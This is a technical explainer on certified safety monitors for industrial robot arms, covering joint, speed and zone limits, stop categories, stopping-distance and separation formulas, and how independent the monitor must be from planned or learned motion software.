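# Certified speed and zone limits around planned or learned robot motion

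## What does a safety-rated motion monitor do?

A safety-rated motion monitor continuously checks an industrial robot arm's position and speed against fixed limits and stops the robot when either reaches a limit. Manufacturers build the monitor into the robot's controller because larger robots swing loads of several hundred kilograms at speeds that leave a bystander little time to step aside. An outside testing body certifies the monitor to a stated reliability, but does not certify the motion software that determines where the arm goes.

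This arrangement took shape when technicians taught robots their movements point by point and watched the result before production began. Software now also generates motion while the robot runs. A planner computes a path from a model of the surroundings, and a learned policy, a trained neural network, turns camera images and other sensor readings directly into movement. Nobody checks this motion before the arm carries it out. A factory could run it under the same limits as a taught program if the monitor keeps people safe whatever the software commands. Otherwise, the factory needs other safeguards as well.

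### The robot cell and its controller

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the American workplace regulator's technical manual, lists four main parts of a robot system: the arm, the controller, a handheld teach pendant for programming, and the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper or a welding torch. A robot cell consists of these parts and the conveyors, fixtures, fences and light curtains around them. The integrator, the company that assembles the cell, is responsible for the risk assessment and usually sets the monitor's limits.

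In a conventional cell, the motion software is a task program, a list of instructions such as "move in a straight line to this point at 500 mm/s". The controller's main computer turns each instruction into a stream of target positions for the motors. The arm's power electronics, called drives, supply the current the motors need to follow these targets, and sensors on the motors measure their actual positions.

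ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the manual for one large manufacturer's monitor, describes how the safety controller connects to this loop. The main computer sends the target positions to the drives and the safety controller at the same time. The safety controller also receives the measured positions, in a separate stream that passes through the main computer, and compares them with the targets. If the difference is larger than the motors' normal lag, the arm is not following its targets, and the robot stops. The safety controller also checks the arm's position and speed against the configured limits, and two processors run this calculation in parallel.

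Older robots had cams on their axes that tripped electrical switches when a joint turned too far, according to *Taming the robot* (Kock, Bredahl and colleagues, 2006), which presented ABB's first electronic replacement. European and North American rules required designers to anticipate any malfunction of the controller's hardware or software, however unlikely. The cams met that requirement but were expensive and inflexible. ABB's replacement was a safety-rated computer in the same cabinet as the robot controller, which used the existing motor sensors to calculate the arm's position independently of that controller. In ABB's current controllers, the safety controller is part of the main computer.

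### Limits and stops

The simplest limit is a permitted range of angles for each joint, such as 90 degrees either way for the base. In one of ABB's examples, the monitor registers a violation when a joint leaves its range, even though the tip of the tool is still in a region that looks safe. A joint-speed limit caps how fast each joint turns. According to the *Safety Functions Table* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light arms, this limit has the greatest influence on the energy a person receives in a collision. It also guards against singularities, arm poses in which a small movement of the tool requires some joint to turn very fast.

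Tool-speed limits apply to the tool centre point, the reference point at the working end of the tool. The monitor calculates this point's speed from the joint readings. According to ABB, the monitor also checks the elbow's speed because, in automatic operation, the path software regulates the speed of the tool but not of the elbow, which sometimes moves faster than the programmed speed.

Zone limits confine the arm to a region of space or keep it out of one. The integrator draws the zone as a three-dimensional shape and encloses the tool, and if necessary the upper arm, in simple solids. The monitor then checks those solids against the boundary. ABB provides up to 16 zones, each with an optional speed limit. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* gives a maximum of eight flat planes. Some monitors also limit the angle of the tool. Kock and colleagues give the example of a high-pressure water jet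 that points sideways when it should point down.

The envelope is all the positions and speeds that these limits permit. A signal from a door switch or a scanner can shrink it during operation by activating a tighter set of limits. Universal Robots specifies that its reduced settings take effect within half a second of an external signal. But the integrator fixes, validates and locks every set of limits in advance, and the task program cannot change the values.

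Robot makers differ on whether the arm brakes before or after it reaches a limit. ABB's design starts braking only after the arm has crossed the limit, so the boundary must be set back from whatever it protects. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Monitoring Function* likewise treats the limit as the trigger for a stop and notes that the arm may come to rest at a different position. Universal Robots' controller instead slows the arm or stops it early so that it does not cross the limit, with a tolerance of 40 mm for planes and 50 mm/s for tool speed.

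An automatic stop of this kind is a protective stop. The emergency stop is a separate function, which a person triggers by pressing the red button. An electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power:

- In a category 0 stop the power goes off at once and mechanical brakes bring the arm to rest. The arm does not keep to its path while it slows.
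- In a category 1 stop the motors decelerate the arm under control, normally along its programmed path, and the power goes off at standstill.
- In a category 2 stop the arm decelerates under control and the power stays on.

The stop category depends on the manufacturer and on what triggers the stop. FANUC's *Dual Check Safety (DCS)* cuts motor power immediately when the arm leaves its permitted positions. Universal Robots uses category 2 when a light curtain or other external device triggers the stop, and category 0 or 1 when the robot exceeds a limit or the controller detects a fault. ABB lets the integrator choose category 0 or 1 for most limits. ABB supervises category 1 stops and switches to category 0 if the arm decelerates too slowly, and in any case after one second.

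After a category 2 stop, the motors hold the arm in place while the monitor checks for movement. This is called monitored standstill, and it lets a worker load a part into the gripper without shutting the robot down. If a supervised joint starts to move, ABB's monitor commands a category 0 stop, although the arm may jerk slightly during the reaction time.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the standard that most machine builders use for safety-related controls, grades each safety function from performance level (PL) a to PL e by its average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to do its job. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by a maker of safety sensors, lists the probability range for each level. The right-hand column below converts these ranges into average running time between dangerous failures, assuming a constant failure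 rate.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The level a function needs depends on the risk. IFA (2017), a guide to the standard from the research institute of the German accident insurers, bases the choice on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether the operator is in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether the operator could still get out of the way. Robot makers generally certify their monitors to PL d. Universal Robots lists a rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for each of its functions, and Doosan Robotics lists about 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. At Doosan's rate, a thousand robots running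 day and night would have three or four dangerous failures of any one function in a year. Such a failure injures someone only if the robot then breaks the limit while a person is within reach.

The grade usually comes with a category, which describes the structure of the circuit and is unrelated to the stop categories. "PL d, Category 3" means that two channels check each other and that no single fault can disable the safety function. ABB adds that the system must detect the fault, where reasonably practicable, before the function is next needed. Several undetected faults together can still defeat a Category 3 system. Of the five categories IFA compares, only Category 4 accounts for accumulated faults. Designers must also guard against common-cause failure, in which one event, such as overheating, disables both channels.

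The standard covers functions that the machine calls on more than once a year, up to continuously, so the hourly failure probability would not become invalid just because a policy reached its limits every day. That probability covers only random hardware failures. For systematic faults, such as errors in the monitor's own software, the standard prescribes careful design and testing. No failure rate covers a zone that the integrator has drawn in the wrong place, and ABB warns against relying on a configuration for personal safety until it has been validated.

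### Working close to people

Joint, speed and zone limits apply only to the robot, and the monitor has no sensors of its own to detect people. ABB describes it as one component of a cell's safety system, normally used with devices such as light barriers that detect where the operator is. Protecting people is fairly simple in a fenced cell, where opening the door stops the robot. Where people and robots share a space, integrators mainly use two methods.

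Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot when a laser scanner or similar device detects someone approaching, and stops it if the person comes closer, so that the robot is at rest before any contact. OSHA stresses that where safety depends on a reduced speed, a safety function has to monitor that speed, so the scanner has to be paired with a speed monitor.

Power and force limiting permits contact but limits its force, pressure or energy to levels that do not injure. The limits depend on whether the contact is transient, where the arm strikes a body part that is free to recoil, or quasi-static, where it pins the body part against something fixed. Universal Robots offers limits on force, mechanical power and momentum, the last chiefly for transient contact. These settings alone do not ensure that contact is safe, because the same arm does more harm with a sharp tool than with a padded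 one. OSHA therefore expects the integrator to identify which body parts the robot could touch, measure the force or pressure of each such contact, and compare it with the permissible value for that body part. Many cells combine power and force limiting with monitoring for people nearby, so that the robot runs fast until somebody approaches.

### Taught, planned and learned motion

To make that list of possible contacts, the integrator needs to know something about how the robot will move, and how much they can know depends on the motion software.

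A technician teaches the arm a path by steering it to each position with the pendant, at no more than 250 mm/s, and storing that position. A person can then stand in the cell and watch the program run at its full speed, which OSHA's glossary calls attended program verification. Afterwards the integrator knows the volume that the arm sweeps, its speed at each point and where the gripper approaches a table edge. This knowledge is incomplete, since OSHA notes that programs are typically complex, that some movements are so rare that they may surprise workers, and that one program can call another with different speeds. Still, the arm repeats a stored set of movements as long as the parts and the surroundings stay the same.

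A planner takes the arm's current pose, a goal and a geometric model of the cell, and searches for a path that avoids collisions in the model. Many planners search by random sampling, so two identical requests can produce different paths, and no one can check every path in advance. The integrator can compare the model with the real cell, test the collision-checking code and run the planner on a large sample of starts and goals. These checks give assurance that the path is clear, provided that everything in the cell is where the model places it. If someone moves a pallet overnight, that assurance no longer holds unless sensors update the model.

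With a learned policy there is less to inspect, because a complete path never exists. The network takes in the latest camera images and joint positions, often with a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of target positions, commonly covering about a second. The robot executes some or all of that sequence, and the network computes the next one from new images. Stop categories also fit learned policies awkwardly. ABB disables category 1 stops during one type of manual steering because the arm has no defined path to follow while it brakes, and a policy that supplies only the next second of movement may leave very little path for braking.

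The integrator has to rely mainly on trials to assess the policy itself, and trials provide weak evidence at the low failure rates required. If dangerous errors occur at a constant rate and a test of *T* hours produces none, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*T*, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, takes three million hours of testing without a dangerous error. That is about 340 years on one robot, or three and a half years on a hundred. The result holds only for the conditions of the test, and the test would have to be repeated if the network were retrained.

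### The argument from the monitor

A learned policy has no safety rating, but neither did the taught program it replaces, so on paper the swap removes nothing that the certification relied on. OSHA's glossary says that the robot's user may write and modify the application program, and it defines a limiting device as one that stops the robot independently of the control program and the application programs. Even software written to respect the limits does not count toward the safety rating. ABB's SafeMove Assistant reads the monitor's settings and plans slower or shorter movements to suit them, but the manual states that it "is not a safety function"; if it fails, the monitor stops the robot.

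In practice the taught program did contribute something. OSHA calls for a separate risk assessment for each of several similar cells in the same plant, partly because the robot's path and pose may differ from one to the next. A path that someone has watched is thus an input to the risk assessment although it has no rating, and generated motion takes that input away. The limits must now carry alone what they and a known path used to carry together. For them to do so, four premises have to be true:

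1. The limits leave room to stop. Whatever the arm is doing when it reaches a limit, it comes to rest before it can hurt anyone on the far side.
2. The monitor is independent. Nothing that the motion software does, by fault or by design, can disable the monitor or corrupt the readings it uses.
3. Stopping is safe. The arm can halt at any moment, in any pose and with any load, without causing harm by halting.
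4. The limits cover the hazards. As long as the arm stays inside its envelope, it cannot injure anyone.

The argument is valid because its four premises cover the three ways a robot can do harm. The first two rule out harm from the robot exceeding its limits, the third rules out harm from stopping, and the fourth rules out harm while the robot stays within its limits. The reasoning doesn't depend on what produced the motion, so if all four premises hold, it makes no difference to safety whether that was a technician, a planner or a neural network.

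## How much room must the limits leave for stopping?

A robot arm keeps moving for some distance after it reaches a limit. The limit protects people only if the integrator places it at least that far from anywhere they might be. For a fast arm, this gap can take up much of the cell, and it must be even larger when the integrator does not know how the arm will move.

### Stopping distance

A stop begins with a reaction time, when the arm keeps moving as before while signals pass through the controller and relays switch. Then the motors or the brakes slow it down. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German accident insurers, the reaction time is almost constant, while the braking distance depends on the load, the speed and how far the arm is stretched out. In a category 0 stop, the braking distance also depends on how hot, worn and dirty the mechanical brakes are.

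Suppose that a tool moves at speed *v*, holds that speed for a reaction time *t*, and then slows at a constant rate *a*. Braking takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If a robot takes 0.1 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s², a tool moving at 2 m/s travels 0.2 m before braking starts and another 0.4 m before it stops, 0.6 m in all. At 0.5 m/s, a quarter of the speed, the total is 0.075 m, an eighth of the distance, so lowering the speed limit is an effective way to save space. The lower limit need not apply in every direction. *Safe Stopping Distance*, a chapter in a Mitsubishi robot manual, gives the example of a robot with fences on all sides but one. The integrator can lower the limit for movement towards the open side only, so the robot loses little production time.

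The formula assumes that the tool does not speed up during the reaction time. If the tool reaches the boundary at 2 m/s while still accelerating at 5 m/s², it is moving at 2.5 m/s when braking starts, and it travels 0.85 m instead of 0.6 m. A tool-speed limit of 2 m/s does not prevent this, because the stop it triggers has the same delay. On a taught path, the integrator can check whether the arm accelerates towards a boundary. With a learned policy, the integrator has to assume that the arm does, unless something else limits the acceleration.

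Manufacturers usually give stopping distances as joint angles, so the distance at the tool also depends on reach. If the base joint overruns by 20 degrees, a tool 2 m from the axis travels 0.7 m.

### Limits that trigger a stop and limits that the arm does not cross

The monitor's design determines how much of this distance the integrator has to allow for. If the monitor triggers the stop when the robot reaches the limit, as ABB's and Doosan's do, the overrun can be large. *New braking distance simulator improves safety and reduces robotic cell footprint*, ABB's announcement for its cell-planning software, mentions robots that halt several metres outside their safety zone. The software simulates the stop, which removes the need for generous safety margins, and ABB says this can save up to 25 per cent of the cell's space.

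For a controller that keeps the arm from crossing the limit, like Universal Robots', the speed it can permit at a distance *D* from the boundary follows from solving the stopping formula for *v*:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*) − *at*

With the same illustrative values, the tool may move at 2 m/s when it is 0.6 m from the boundary, at 1.3 m/s when it is 0.3 m away, and at about 0.6 m/s when it is 0.1 m away. It can use nearly all the space up to the protected area, but it must move slowly near the edge. Under a limit that triggers the stop, the tool can run at 2 m/s up to the limit. However, the limit has to lie 0.6 m short of the protected area, and the strip in between can't be used for production.

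FANUC sells both designs in one product. According to FANUC America's *DCS Stop Position Prediction* (2025), the default position check can allow slight zone violations. An optional function predicts where the arm would stop, based on its speed, payload and other factors, and stops the arm before it crosses the boundary. The monitor does this by enlarging its model of the arm to cover the predicted stop. The enlarged model can touch a boundary that the arm is only passing, and FANUC America notes that zones can trigger even when the robot is not moving towards them.

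A prediction can also be too short. If the gripper holds something heavier than the payload in the monitor's settings, the arm may brake more slowly than the calculation assumes. This is unlikely in a cell that handles one kind of part, but more of a concern when a learned policy picks up whatever is in front of the camera.

### Distance to an approaching person

Unlike a zone boundary, a person may walk towards the robot while it is stopping. Designers conventionally assume that people walk and reach at 1.6 m/s, a figure DGUV takes from the standard EN ISO 13855. Even a fenced cell needs this calculation. The arm in the illustration takes 0.5 s to stop from 2 m/s, and someone who opens the door and walks in covers 0.8 m in that time. If the arm could be within 0.8 m of the door, DGUV's guide calls for a lock that keeps the door shut until the danger has passed.

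In a cell without a fence, speed and separation monitoring has to keep enough distance for both movements. Let *v*ᵣ be the robot's speed towards the person, *v*ₕ the person's speed towards the robot, *T* the reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *C* a safety margin. The robot needs *T* + *v*ᵣ/*a* seconds to stop, and the person keeps walking throughout. The required distance is

*d* = *v*ₕ(*T* + *v*ᵣ/*a*) + *v*ᵣ*T* + *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*) + *C*

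Solving for the robot's speed gives the highest speed that is permissible at a given distance:

*v*ᵣ = √(*v*ₕ² + *a*²*T*² + 2*a*(*d* − *C*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) test their own controller against this rule as a baseline. They set the person's speed to 1.6 m/s, the reaction time to 0.15 s, the braking rate to 2.5 m/s² and the margin to 0.25 m. The table uses these values, and the remaining 0.25 m in every row is the margin.

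| Distance to the person | Permitted robot speed | Person covers during the stop | Robot covers during the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 m | 0 | 0.24 m | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.15 m |
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.14 m | 0.61 m |
| 3 m | 2.08 m/s | 1.57 m | 1.18 m |

At 1 m, the person's movement uses four times as much of the distance as the robot's. Stronger brakes still help, mainly by shortening the time the person can keep walking.

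The result rests on several assumptions:

- The person walks straight at the robot at a constant speed, and the robot moves straight at the person.
- The robot holds its speed during the reaction time and then brakes evenly.
- The sensor measures the true distance between the nearest points of the person and the arm.
- The two are closest at the moment when the robot comes to rest.

The assumption about direction is cautious, since people usually walk past a robot. The assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s is less cautious, because someone who runs or lunges moves faster, so the margin has to cover cases the assumptions miss. If the person moves at 2 m/s, the permitted robot speed at a distance of 1 m falls from 0.56 to 0.43 m/s.

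This rule comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which breaks the required distance into six terms. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated them in *Safe physical HRI* for a KUKA arm with a top speed of 1 m/s. Three terms are the distances travelled by the person (0.85 m), by the robot during its reaction time (0.10 m) and by the robot while braking (0.22 m). The fourth is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the last two cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. These other three terms were zero or negligible in this set-up, so the total was 1.17 m. At a robot speed of 0.42 m/s, the total was 0.60 m.

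Svarny and colleagues calculated the robot's braking distance from its average speed during the stop, which is correct if the robot decelerates at a constant rate. They describe this as a slight departure from the specification's very conservative requirements. Assuming full speed until the robot stops would raise the total to 1.38 m. They made a separate allowance for the size of the body parts around the points their camera tracked.

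### Margins for unknown motion

All these formulas require a stopping time or a braking rate, but on a known path the integrator can measure the stop directly. They run the program, trigger a stop where the arm is fastest or closest to the fence, and measure the overrun. DGUV lists several ways to measure it, from a recording function in the controller to a light barrier and a tape measure. Svarny and colleagues took their robot's top speed from an uninterrupted run of the task, because the specification requires the worst case "over the entire course of the application".

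Generated motion has no fixed course, so the integrator can test many examples and still miss the stop that needs the most room. The margin therefore has to cover the worst combination of pose, speed, payload and tool that the envelope permits, even if the software never produces it.

Manufacturers' data sheets do not establish that worst case. Their figures cover the three joints with the largest travel. According to *Robot stopping distances and times*, part of the specification for an ABB arm, the tests move one joint at a time, and the distance can be longer if several joints move together. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* gives the same warning. A planner or a learned policy will normally move several joints at once. For category 0 stops, Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* gives mean values from tests and simulations, so some stops will be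 longer than the published figure. These stops also vary with the individual brakes and the friction in the joints, according to *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1*, from the specification of another ABB arm. DGUV treats all such figures as standard values that the integrator has to validate under real conditions.

The direction of the stop is uncertain too. A category 1 stop on a taught path normally keeps the arm in space that somebody has already watched it cross, but a category 0 stop can carry it elsewhere. When nobody knows the path, the margin has to apply in every direction the arm could be moving.

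Suppose a tool may move anywhere in a square 4 m wide, and the integrator sets a trigger-type limit back from all four sides by the stopping distance. The table shows the share of the square that remains inside the limit, with a reaction time of 0.1 s. The right-hand columns show the results for half the braking rate, as might happen when the robot carries a heavy part with its arm fully extended.

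| Speed limit | Setback at 5 m/s² | Usable area | Setback at 2.5 m/s² | Usable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.075 m | 93% | 0.10 m | 90% |
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 81% | 0.30 m | 72% |
| 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 49% | 1.00 m | 25% |

At 2 m/s, the usable area falls from about half of the square to a quarter if the integrator assumes the slower braking rate throughout. An integrator who knew that the arm never stretches out near the edge while holding a heavy part could use the smaller setback.

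An integrator may also need fewer safety-rated limits if the robot runs a taught program. DGUV's guide calls for such limits, or equivalent protection such as a sufficiently strong fence, at least where people are often present, for instance at loading stations. In its example layout, the user program alone keeps the robot away from the fence beside storage areas and traffic routes. If people work on only one side of the 4 m square, a setback of 0.6 m on that side leaves 85 per cent of the area. A learned policy gives no comparable assurance that the arm will stay away from the other three sides, and protecting them with the same setback reduces the usable area to 49 per cent.

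The integrator can recover some of this space by nesting zones. In the 2 m/s example, an outer strip 0.6 m wide could have its own speed limit of 0.5 m/s, with the final position limit 0.075 m from the edge. The tool could then work slowly in most of the strip, and if it entered too fast, the monitor would stop it by the edge. At the faster braking rate, this makes 93 per cent of the square usable, though almost half of that only at low speed. The motion software has to slow the tool before it reaches the strip to avoid triggering a stop.

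Where people approach the robot, the integrator can likewise use either a fixed worst-case distance or one that the monitor recalculates during operation. A fixed distance measured from the robot's base has to include the arm's full reach, because the arm might be stretched out towards the person. For Svarny and colleagues' robot, this added 0.8 m to the 1.17 m. The addition isn't needed if the distance is measured from the arm's moving parts.

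*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workstation where learned policies fit and solder motor cables. During production, the team used a fixed stop zone that covered the whole working area. They also evaluated a version that surrounds each link of the arm with a sphere whose radius grows with the link's speed. With their parameters, the radius is about 0.49 m at rest and 0.59 m at 1 m/s. The calculation needs only the arm's present position and speed, so it works for previously unseen motion, but its result is only as reliable as its stopping figures. Kim and colleagues allow 0.01 s and 5 mm for braking. Stopping from 1 m/s within those limits would require a deceleration of 100 m/s², 40 times what Parma and colleagues assume. A margin of 0.21 m partly compensates for this. The monitor is an uncertified research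 prototype.

Other methods calculate every position that the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), these methods let a robot keep working while a person is only about 0.2 m away, provided that sensors track the person's pose continuously.

Universal Robots' certified monitor can limit the arm's stopping time and stopping distance directly. Universal Robots says the monitor continuously checks how quickly the arm could stop from its present motion. If the stop would take too long or too much space, the controller reduces the speed. The tolerances are 50 ms for time and 40 mm for distance. With a stopping-time limit of 0.3 s and the 50 ms tolerance, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers at most 0.56 m during the stop, plus whatever they cover before the sensor responds. The integrator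 can use that figure for any motion, taught or generated, without first finding the worst pose for stopping. But the arm may have to move more slowly, especially where it brakes less strongly. With a stopping-distance limit of 0.3 m and a reaction time of 0.1 s, the tool could move at 1.3 m/s where the arm can brake at 5 m/s², but only at 1 m/s where it can brake at half that rate.

None of these margins covers a braking failure. To allow for a single fault, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* tells integrators to assume that each joint runs on to its mechanical end stop, and to add 500 ms to the stopping time. A person can walk 0.8 m in the extra 500 ms. The allowance is much the same for generated motion, because an arm that can run to its end stops needs the same space whatever path it was following.

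## When is the monitor independent of the motion software?

A limit set far enough from people protects them only if the monitor detects that the arm has reached it. A single fault in the motion software could send the arm to that limit and also disable the monitor or give it false data. The monitor would then fail to stop the arm, however large the margin.

The monitor is independent of the motion software if nothing the software does makes the monitor more likely to fail. More exactly, let *F* be the event that the monitor would fail to stop the arm if the arm reached a limit now, and let *p* be the probability of *F* that follows from the monitor's certified failure rate. Independence requires that

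P(*F* | *S*) ≤ *p*

for every behaviour *S* of the motion software, including a crash, a wrong output or a long delay.

Independence restricts only how the motion software can affect the monitor, so a planner may read the monitor's limits and plan within them. The motion software may also send data to the monitor, as long as wrong data can only cause a needless stop or the monitor checks the data against a source that the software cannot alter.

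A small breach of independence matters because certified failure rates are low. If, once in a year of continuous running, the program around a learned policy commands an excessive speed and sends the monitor a wrong tool length that hides it, the failure rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 600 times the maximum that Universal Robots lists for a safety function.

### Kinds of separation

Full independence has five parts:

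- The monitor has its own processors and memory, and no power fault can corrupt the monitor and the motion software together.
- The monitor has its own sensors, or it cross-checks shared sensors well enough to detect a false reading.
- The motion software cannot change the limits, the tool dimensions or any other setting that the monitor uses.
- The motion software cannot delay the monitor's calculation or its stop command.
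- No other event, such as overheating, electrical interference or a mistake in a specification, disables the monitor while also making the motion software err.

Checks on messages can sometimes replace physical separation, which matters in ABB's controllers because the measured joint positions pass through the main computer. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues describe a general method for sending safety data through unrated equipment in *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019), IFA's guide to ISO 13849-1. The sender numbers and time-stamps each message and adds a checksum, so the receiver can detect lost, repeated, late or altered messages. A delay then causes a stop instead of hiding a violation. Test rules limit undetected errors to 1 per cent of the permissible failure rate, or 10⁻⁸ per hour for PL d. Universal Robots' list of error codes, *C283 Safety system*, includes a code for too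 many lost safety messages in a row from the joints.

The monitor also needs a way to stop the arm without the motion software's help, such as cutting the motor power. A category 1 stop is less independent of the motion software because it relies on the programmed path. ABB supervises the deceleration only when the safety controller, not the robot controller, starts the stop. Some legged robots lack this separation because they depend on a learned policy even to stop.

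### Redundancy and common-cause failure

A PL d, Category 3 monitor has two channels, and its failure rate depends on three quantities. One is how often each channel fails dangerously. Another is diagnostic coverage, the share of those dangerous failures that the system detects:

diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failures / all dangerous failures

ISO 13849-1 classifies diagnostic coverage below 60 per cent as none, 60 to 90 per cent as low, 90 to 99 per cent as medium and anything higher as high. Detecting a fault counts only if the system then reaches a safe state in time.

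The remaining quantity is the rate of common-cause failure. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines common-cause failure as the concurrent failure of separate channels. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, also give a NASA definition, which includes any failures from a shared cause during a mission, even if they happen at different times. The NASA definition suits a motion monitor well because a hidden fault can persist for months before the arm next reaches a limit.

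Few designers can estimate how often shared causes lead to failures, so ISO 13849-1 provides a checklist of measures against them. A design needs at least 65 of the 100 points, and each measure earns either all its points or none.

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles in the channels | 20 |
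| Physical separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overloading | 15 |
| Protection against unfavourable environmental conditions | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible common-cause failures during development | 5 |
| Training of designers and maintainers | 5 |

A design with no physical separation and no diversity loses 35 points and still scores exactly 65. Two identical channels side by side can therefore pass this check, even though they share any design errors.

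IEC 61508 uses a beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that disable the other channel too. According to Hauke and colleagues, the simplified method in ISO 13849-1 equates 65 points with a β of 2 per cent. Let λ be each channel's rate of undetected dangerous failures and *T* the time over which hidden failures can accumulate. With the simplifications in Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One*, which include immediate repair of detected faults, the failure rate of a two-channel system is

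(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ

The first term is the rate at which both channels fail separately, and the second is the rate of shared failures. Suppose each channel has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, about one in 114 years, and nobody tests for hidden failures during a service life of 200,000 hours, or roughly 20 years.

| Diagnostic coverage | β | Separate failures per hour | Shared failures per hour | Proportion from shared causes |
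|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 51% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 86% |
| 99% | 2% | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 91% |
| 99% | 10% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% |

Better diagnostics lower both rates, but they lower the rate of separate failures far more, so most of the remaining failures have shared causes. Testing for hidden failures every year would divide the separate failures by 20 and leave the shared ones unchanged. However good the components are, a second channel cannot improve on a single one by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 50 at 2 per cent and 10 at 10 per cent. Hauke and colleagues write that a β of 10 per cent or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy, a more pessimistic conclusion than this formula gives. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a technical report from 2026, uses Markov models for more accurate results. These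 models track a system as it moves between working, partly failed and failed states.

The formula leaves out design errors because, as Analog Devices notes, engineers generally think the contribution of such errors can't be quantified. But most of the ways motion software can undermine a monitor are design errors.

### One encoder for both channels

If both channels take a joint's position from the same encoder, the sensor that measures how far a motor has turned, they can both get the same wrong position. Many encoders output the sine and cosine of the angle, and the monitor can check that the squares of these signals add up to 1. According to IFA's *Do safe drive controls also require safe position encoders?* (2013), this check detects at least 99 per cent of dangerous faults in the electronics and wiring. But if the encoder's shaft comes loose from the motor, the signals still pass the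 check even though they no longer follow the joint.

In this arrangement, the monitor and the motion software share sensors. A sensor fault that hides a joint's movement from the monitor may also cause a policy using the same reading to drive the joint too far.

IFA accepts three remedies. The designer can show that the coupling is strong enough to rule out breakage, fit two encoders that no single fault can disable together, or use a safety-rated encoder. Comparing the reading with the expected movement also helps, but IFA considers this difficult in practice and unsuitable where outside forces act on the joint, as gravity does on a vertical axis. If a joint sags while its target is constant, a detached encoder can also give a constant reading, so the comparison does not reveal the fault.

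ABB's monitor relies on a comparison of this type, so the motion software supplies one of the two positions compared. A wrong target still does not hide a violation, because if the arm follows the target across a limit, both the target and the measured position are outside that limit.

### Payload and tool data from the program

A monitor needs the payload to predict how the arm will stop, and the tool's dimensions to calculate where the tool's tip is. Universal Robots lets the task program set the payload, and *How to change payload and center of gravity settings using URScript* (2019) warns that incorrect settings can lead to unsafe operation. The company's error codes show that the safety system rejects a mass, centre of gravity or inertia outside the allowed range. This check does not detect a wrong value within the range, such as 1 kg for an 8 kg part.

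If the tool length in the monitor's settings is wrong, the monitor miscalculates the tip's speed and position. Suppose the base joint turns at 2 radians per second and the settings put the tip 1 m from the axis. The monitor calculates a speed of 2 m/s. If the actual tool is 0.3 m longer than the one in the settings, the tip moves at 2.6 m/s and can be 0.3 m past a zone boundary before the monitor detects the violation.

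In both cases the monitor no longer has separate configuration data. To restore this separation for tools, ABB requires a safety-rated network connection to supervise the choice of tool. For example, a tool changer could report which tool is attached without involving the task program.

ABB offers a payload check on one family of collaborative arms. After the arm grips a part, the program selects a payload and the arm makes a short straight movement. The monitor compares the measured joint torques with those its own model predicts for each configured payload, and accepts the selected payload only if it matches the measurements. In the manual's example, the arm lifts the part 60 mm at 100 mm/s.

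This works for a cell with a few known parts. The integrator can configure at most eight payloads, and the result is undefined if the robot picks up anything else. An outside force during the test movement can make the monitor accept the wrong payload. The monitor also doesn't detect a change outside the designated zones, so the integrator must ensure that the gripper cannot drop a part elsewhere. A learned policy that picks mixed objects from a bin easily breaks these conditions.

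Permanently setting the payload to the heaviest possible value is usually cautious for stopping distance, but not for contact force. The monitor estimates contact force from joint torques after allowing for the configured payload, so a setting that is 5 kg too high can make the estimated vertical force wrong by about 50 N.

### Limits selected by the program

If the task program can choose between a cell's wide and tight sets of limits, the monitor enforces whichever set the program selects, even if that set is unsuitable. The monitor still works as designed, but the program controls part of its configuration. The monitor therefore guarantees only the loosest combination of limits that the program can select.

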